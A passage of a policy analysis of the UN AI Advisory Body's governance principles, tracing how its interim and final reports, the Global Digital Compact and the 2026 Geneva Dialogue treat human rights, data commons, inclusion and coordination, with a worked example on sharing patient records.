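In paragraph 55, the UN AI Advisory Body called the UN's founding values "a robust foundation and compass". It did not explain which obligations apply to AI or what they require. Paragraph 56 is mostly about process and gives the Global Digital Compact as an example of deliberation among many stakeholders.

The heading of Principle 5 lists instruments that differ widely in legal force. The Charter is a treaty that binds all 193 UN members, and its Article 103 makes it prevail over their other treaty obligations. Human rights treaties bind only the states that ratify them. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy, and the US has done the same with the companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the Advisory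 Body cited in paragraphs 6 and 62, is a resolution, not a treaty, although lawyers regard parts of it as binding custom. The SDGs are political aims, so a state that misses them breaks no law. Derechos Digitales observed that they depend on "political will".

A project can advance an SDG and still violate a right. The SDGs include better health and less crime, and a government could cite either to justify an intrusive surveillance system. Derechos Digitales warned that the SDGs "shouldn't be used as an excuse to promote non-compliant technology". The Advisory Body did not intend that, but it made the problem slightly worse in paragraph 4 by calling progress towards the SDGs a "key measure" of its own success and offering no similar measure for human rights. The sensible reading is that the binding commitments set limits and the SDGs help to choose among the options within them.

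Companies are another difficulty because they are not parties to human rights treaties, which instead oblige states to protect people from abuses by companies. The UN's non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which its Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, say that companies too have a responsibility to respect human rights. Kaye pointed out that the Advisory Body had not cited the Guiding Principles, and APC wanted Principle 5 to demand accountability from corporations that build and sell AI. Principle 2 can fill part of this gap, since a state that passes a binding law on AI companies is also carrying out its treaty duty to protect people's rights.

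Kaye praised Principle 5 but thought it "could have been the first principle, providing a foundation for everything else". Derechos Digitales similarly proposed making the Charter and the Universal Declaration a principle that cuts across all the others. The Advisory Body did not rank its principles, so moving this one to the top would have had no automatic effect. But it would have suggested that the others operate within human rights law, which would have helped with the conflicts inside Principles 2 and 3.

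Kaye's more damaging point was that the interim report never mentions the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), even though the High Commissioner and the UN's independent experts had already done significant work on AI. It does refer, in paragraph 73, to the Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine each other's human rights records. Kaye called OHCHR one of the UN's most poorly resourced institutions and wanted it to have a central role, because otherwise a new AI body might interpret human rights law by itself, with less experience. *AI Global Governance* (2024), by the civil society organisations GPD and ECNL, adds that the Advisory Body had looked to existing institutions as models without assessing how well they would protect human rights.

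In 2026, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) and the free expression group ARTICLE 19 (2026) were still asking the UN to draw on OHCHR's work in its Global Dialogue. Outside the UN, states have gone further in putting AI under binding human rights law. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites the Council of Europe's AI convention, open for signature since September 2024, which creates a legal duty to respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

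### Patient records in a data commons

A health ministry holds the records of eight million patients. A university and a foreign company ask it to put the records into a regional data commons so that they can train a model to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The country has few radiologists, and the model could save many lives. The patients gave their information to doctors to get treatment, and nobody asked them whether it could be used to train AI.

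Principle 3 doesn't settle whether the ministry should share the medical records. The UN AI Advisory Body wanted data commons for purposes that include public health, which favours sharing, but medical records are personal data, which favours caution. The ministry could cite paragraph 51 whether it agreed or refused. If it turned to national law, it might find only an old statute that lets it share records "for public purposes". Principle 2 doesn't settle the question either, because its list includes both well-being and missed uses.

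Principle 5 is more useful because it refers to a body of law with an established method. Under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may not interfere with privacy arbitrarily or unlawfully, and human rights bodies assess whether an interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The Advisory Body mentioned none of these tests under Principle 5. Derechos Digitales asked it to expand on them, citing a report by the High Commissioner for Human Rights, and ARTICLE 19 has said that states using biometric technology have a duty to meet the same three tests and not to discriminate.

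Legality requires a public law precise enough for patients to foresee how the ministry might use their records. A phrase like "for public purposes" would probably be too vague. If so, the ministry has to refuse for now, however good the model is, and ask parliament for a law that specifies the use, the safeguards and the penalties for abuse.

Once that law exists, the ministry has to ask whether it could achieve the same result with less intrusion. A model that reads chest X-rays needs images and confirmed diagnoses, but not names, addresses or psychiatric notes, and a few hundred thousand images may be enough. AlgorithmWatch would also have the ministry ask whether a simpler system, easier to test and explain, could do the job. The developers might not need a shared pool of data, because federated learning would let them send the model to each hospital's computers and take away only its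 updated settings. *Responsible AI Governance* recommends anonymising data before it enters a commons. This helps, but a rare disease combined with a birth date and a small town can still identify a person.

The ministry then has to decide whether the expected benefit justifies the remaining intrusion. Saving lives carries great weight in law as well as policy, because the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights recognises a right to health. The ministry must weigh this against the risks that data will leak, that insurers and employers might want it, and that patients will lose trust and start hiding symptoms from their doctors. It could probably justify keeping stripped-down images on hospital computers with access only for tuberculosis research, but almost certainly not pooling eight million full records for any company to use for any purpose. If most of the images came from city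 hospitals, the ministry would also have to check that the model worked for rural patients, or it could breach the rule against discrimination.

Derechos Digitales would have stopped the project earlier, because it believes nobody should reuse data from public services to train AI "without specific knowledge and consent by affected people and groups". That is stricter than many privacy laws, which allow some medical research without individual consent if there are other safeguards. A model trained only on data from people who consent may also work badly for those who refuse, because the two groups may differ. Under the three tests, two conscientious ministries could still reach different conclusions about consent, but each would have to give reasons that a court could examine.

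The tests also bind the ministry and not the company. If the company takes a copy of the images abroad and uses it to build a product for insurers, treaty rights give the patients no direct claim against the company. They would need a contract that the ministry can enforce, or a law in the company's own country of the kind paragraph 49 calls for.

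## What the September 2024 final report kept, dropped and added

In its final report of 19 September 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body kept all five principles. Paragraph 47 repeats their headings with only small edits, such as "Charter of the United Nations" for "UN Charter", and keeps the unexplained mix of "must" and "should". *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), by Global Partners Digital, a digital rights group that had supported the members throughout the process, also notes that the principles stayed the same.

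The final report dropped the interim report's eleven paragraphs explaining the principles, including the call for binding norms and the corrective steps for excluded communities. In their place is Box 7, a one-page summary of feedback. The Advisory Body never withdrew the eleven paragraphs, so they remain the best guide to what the headings mean. But a government that dislikes a sentence in them can now point out that the final report omits it.

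### What respondents wanted

According to paragraph 2, the Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. It also held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, and over 40 meetings with governments, UN bodies and others. The United Nations press release *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) gives slightly different totals of over 50 engagements and more than 2,000 participants. Two surveys, of about 350 and 120 experts, covered AI's risks and benefits, not the principles.

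In Box 7, the Advisory Body reported that Principle 5 had the strongest support across all groups. Governments asked how to define and secure the public interest, which Principle 2 had left open, and wanted data rules that prioritised privacy. Companies wanted clear policies that built on existing regulation. Academics liked that the principles were universal but wanted better engagement with stakeholders. Many international and civil society organisations wanted governance that could respond quickly to new technology, and some respondents asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth".

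Box 7 is the Advisory Body's own summary of its feedback and does not include counts or respondents' names, so readers can't tell whether Principle 5 led by a wide margin or how many people asked for enforcement. The result is still plausible, though Principle 5 may have led partly because it is easy to support. A government can endorse the Charter and human rights law without accepting any new duty, whereas Principle 2 would commit it to regulating its own companies.

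### Seven recommendations and their links to the principles

The Advisory Body wrote that the principles had guided its recommendations (paragraph 84), but it rarely showed how. The table lists each recommendation with the principles it seems to serve best.

| Recommendation | What it would do | Principle | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks | 1 and 4 | Inference |
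| 2. Policy dialogue | Bring states and others together twice a year to compare rules and share incidents | 4 and 5 | Paragraph 101 for Principle 5; inference for 4 |
| 3. Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards, and find gaps | 4 and 5 | Paragraph 101 for Principle 5; inference for 4 |
| 4. Capacity development network | Link centres that offer training, computing power and data | 1 | Inference |
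| 5. Global fund for AI | Pay for computing power, data sets and models in countries that lack them | 1 | Inference |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Agree on principles and model contracts for training data | 3 | Paragraph 49 |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | 4 | Inference |

In paragraph 49, the Advisory Body reported requests for new functions to put Principle 3 into practice, and the data framework is evidently its answer. Paragraph 101, which introduces the dialogue and the standards exchange, cites Principle 5 for the idea that governance should rest on international norms. The interim report had cited Principle 4 for this, apparently by mistake. The Advisory Body also connected Principle 1 to its survey of existing AI initiatives (paragraph 58), but not to any particular recommendation.

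Principle 2 is missing from the table. The Advisory Body did describe the capacity network and the fund as serving the public interest, because they would support work the market neglects. That covers the part of Principle 2 about public investment. Binding rules for companies, the more controversial part, have no recommendation of their own and are mentioned only in passing. Box 6, on what experts said about AI's effects on society, calls for "binding commitments" against deepfakes because voluntary ones are not enough. Box 9, mainly about open-source AI, lists binding norms among the things developers need.

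### Paying for inclusion

The Advisory Body's main evidence under Principle 1 was that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven sampled AI initiatives. Another 44 had joined only one or two. The Advisory Body argued that their limited participation also affects what gets discussed, because subjects that matter more to the missing regions, such as access to computing power and AI in armed conflict, seldom reach the agenda.

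The Advisory Body's count is a better measure of participation than of exclusion, partly because some states were absent by choice. Brazil and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but not the ministerial statement from the next AI summit, in Seoul, while Mexico endorsed only the Seoul statement. Several of the initiatives also accept new adherents. The Advisory Body acknowledged this in a footnote but doubted that openness alone would bring in enough states quickly enough.

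In Box 8, the Advisory Body estimated that building AI capacity would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind help from companies. By its estimate, this was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. It also wrote that advanced economies have "both the capability and duty" to help others build capacity (paragraph 143), a firmer statement of rich states' obligations than any in the interim report.

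However, the final report proposed no way to make anyone contribute to the AI fund, and the precedents were discouraging. Since 2017, the private sector had given a total of $83,155 to the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which finances development projects. The AI fund aimed only to put "a floor under the AI divide" by paying for things like small models that advise farmers in their own language. It would not guarantee any country access to the most advanced computing resources.

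### Coordination without supervision

The Advisory Body retreated most on Principle 4. It replaced the supervisory structure in its interim report with a proposal for a small office that would draw on existing UN staff where possible and act as "glue" between the other proposals. The office would organise meetings, support the scientific panel and advise the Secretary-General, but would have no supervisory powers. This partly met the objections from APC and Nordås.

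The Advisory Body also lowered its ambitions for common rules. It wrote in paragraph 105 that global governance of all aspects of AI is "impossible and undesirable", because states have different interests and priorities. That should reassure those who feared that harmonisation would override national law. The Advisory Body was less firm about universality. Paragraph 108 would allow either all member states or a smaller, regionally balanced group to take part in the dialogue, depending on the subject. A rotating group might have better discussions, but the states outside it would again have to accept what others had worked out.

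In paragraph 50, the Advisory Body reported feedback that states would need treaty obligations before they could set up "harder" functions such as monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that the case for doing so "was not yet made". This is consistent with Principle 2, which left enforcement to states, because a national regulator can fine a company without an international inspectorate.

The interim report called on states to enforce their norms "consistently". That fits awkwardly with having no international body to check what each state does, because consistency then depends on goodwill and on whatever regulators learn from one another. In paragraph 50 of the final report, the Advisory Body wrote of what "the feedback" noted, as if respondents had agreed, although Box 7 on the previous page records requests for a body with enforcement powers. By paragraph 181 it had more or less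 adopted the sceptical view of such a body as its own, and it added the practical reason that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation.

The final report left open the possibility of creating a stronger agency later. Possible triggers in paragraph 207 include the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". But in paragraph 206 the Advisory Body warned that waiting for a threat to appear might make any response too late. It hoped that regular scientific assessments would give enough warning. That could work if states negotiated the agency's powers in advance, but the Advisory Body did not recommend that they do so.

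### Human rights, data and competition

In Box 7, the Advisory Body called its commitment to human rights "cross-cutting" and applied it to all seven recommendations. This is close to what Kaye and Derechos Digitales had asked for, though Principle 5 stayed in fifth place. A footnote lists the relevant treaties and describes the SDGs as "non-binding commitments". Box 7 does not set out the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, so a ministry would still have to look elsewhere for a method.

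The final report partly answered Kaye's complaint that the UN human rights office, OHCHR, was missing. The Advisory Body wanted OHCHR to take part in work on standards (paragraph 121) and suggested it could contribute to the dialogue on human rights accountability. It also mentioned the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Kaye had noticed were missing too. But OHCHR did not get the central role he wanted. In its plan for the AI office's first year, the Advisory Body named ITU (telecommunications), UNCTAD (trade and development) and UNESCO to help lead a steering committee. OHCHR could join only as one of the "other relevant" entities.

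The final report also discusses competition law, though not in its recommendations. The Advisory Body suggested a workshop on using it against concentrated power among technology companies (paragraph 108) and correctly noted that competition policy remains a matter for national and regional authorities (paragraph 172). A country whose start-ups depend on a foreign company's models therefore has to hope that the company's home regulator will act.

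The Advisory Body recognised that the same data may both need protection and be useful for training AI. Its main suggestion in Box 14 was the data trust, in which the data's owners set the terms of access. For the health ministry with eight million patient records, a trust could limit use to tuberculosis research and keep the images away from insurers. This is much more specific than paragraph 51 of the interim report. The final report also mentions fair compensation for data subjects, which partly addresses IT for Change's concern about who profits.

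The conflict between privacy and use remains, however. The global data framework would not create new data rights or "prescribe how existing rights apply internationally" (para. 175), and its results need not be binding law (para. 170). If patients object to the trust and their country's privacy law is weak, they cannot rely on the framework to protect them. The Advisory Body offered better tools for sharing data but still did not say when a government must refuse to share it.

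### What states adopted

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out. They had been negotiating it for months, so its overlap with the report doesn't prove that the Advisory Body persuaded them, although the Compact does mention the fund the Advisory Body proposed.

The Compact's AI commitments, which appear in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, include the scientific panel and the dialogue almost as proposed. States were more cautious about the rest. They asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" instead of creating a fund, and called on standards bodies to collaborate but did not set up an exchange. They also asked for a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's digital work in general, building on the existing technology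 envoy's office.

Data governance went to a separate group under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development. According to IISD's *Working Group on Data Governance at All Levels Established*, it has 27 state and 27 non-state members. This equal split is closer to the multistakeholder governance Kaye wanted than anything in the UN's new AI bodies. The group's task is to hold a dialogue and write a report, expected by the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*.

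The UN General Assembly settled the details of the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in its resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members who serve for three years in their personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. These rules put Principle 1 into practice better than the Advisory Body's call for "diverse representation" did, because anyone can check whether the UN has followed them.

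In other respects the General Assembly chose something weaker than the Advisory Body had proposed. The panel produces one annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs. The Advisory Body had also wanted quarterly digests and special reports on new risks. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, instead of twice a year as proposed, and its listed subjects do not include sharing information about AI incidents. The secretariat must use existing resources. Travel support for delegates from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions, so a small state with the right to attend may be unable to pay for the travel.

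The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military AI. This is a serious restriction for Principle 5, because the Charter's first purpose is peace and security, and the Advisory Body had claimed "unique legitimacy" for the UN in this field. States discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere, under a treaty on conventional weapons, but many AI systems have both civilian and military uses, and a panel that may assess only the civilian uses will have an incomplete view of the risks.

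### The Geneva Dialogue and the American objection

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The scientific panel presented a preliminary report, completed in three months, and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Wang and Chen (2026), in Xinhua's Chinese-language *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, report that panel member Song Haitao described a gap in the Global South's ability to assess AI, audit its safety and set standards. Taking part in the Dialogue won't close this gap, which Principle 1 covers.

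The Dialogue is a discussion forum that produces co-chairs' summaries and contributions to later UN reviews, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains. The title of Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) suggests a joint decision instead. Xinhua is China's state news agency, and China has long favoured a leading role for the UN in AI governance. Participants did call for a move from abstract ethics to implementation, much as respondents in Box 7 had done two years earlier. ITU, UNESCO, the UN's digital technology office and the Secretary-General's office form the secretariat. OHCHR is again not part of it, although human rights is one of the Dialogue's subjects.

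Whether this amounts to universal buy-in depends largely on the US, home to most of the leading AI companies. The General Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution without a vote because no state insisted on one, but some states may not have been enthusiastic. A month later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the US rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the vote was 117 to 2, with the US and Paraguay against. In March 2024, under the previous president, the US had sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed unanimously.

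The American objection is a little odd, since neither the panel nor the Dialogue can control anything. The Advisory Body had given up supervision partly because states didn't want it, and it still didn't win over the US, whose agreement mattered most. A stronger proposal would probably have won less support. The vote shows that a large majority was willing to go ahead without the US, which is closer to Bryson's "widest possible" buy-in than to the "universal" buy-in in Principle 4.

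The American position also doesn't rule out Principle 2, at least in theory, because a government can reject global governance and still regulate its own companies. If it doesn't regulate them, other states can regulate what those companies sell in their markets, but they have less influence over how the systems are built.

The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs have to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when states may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.
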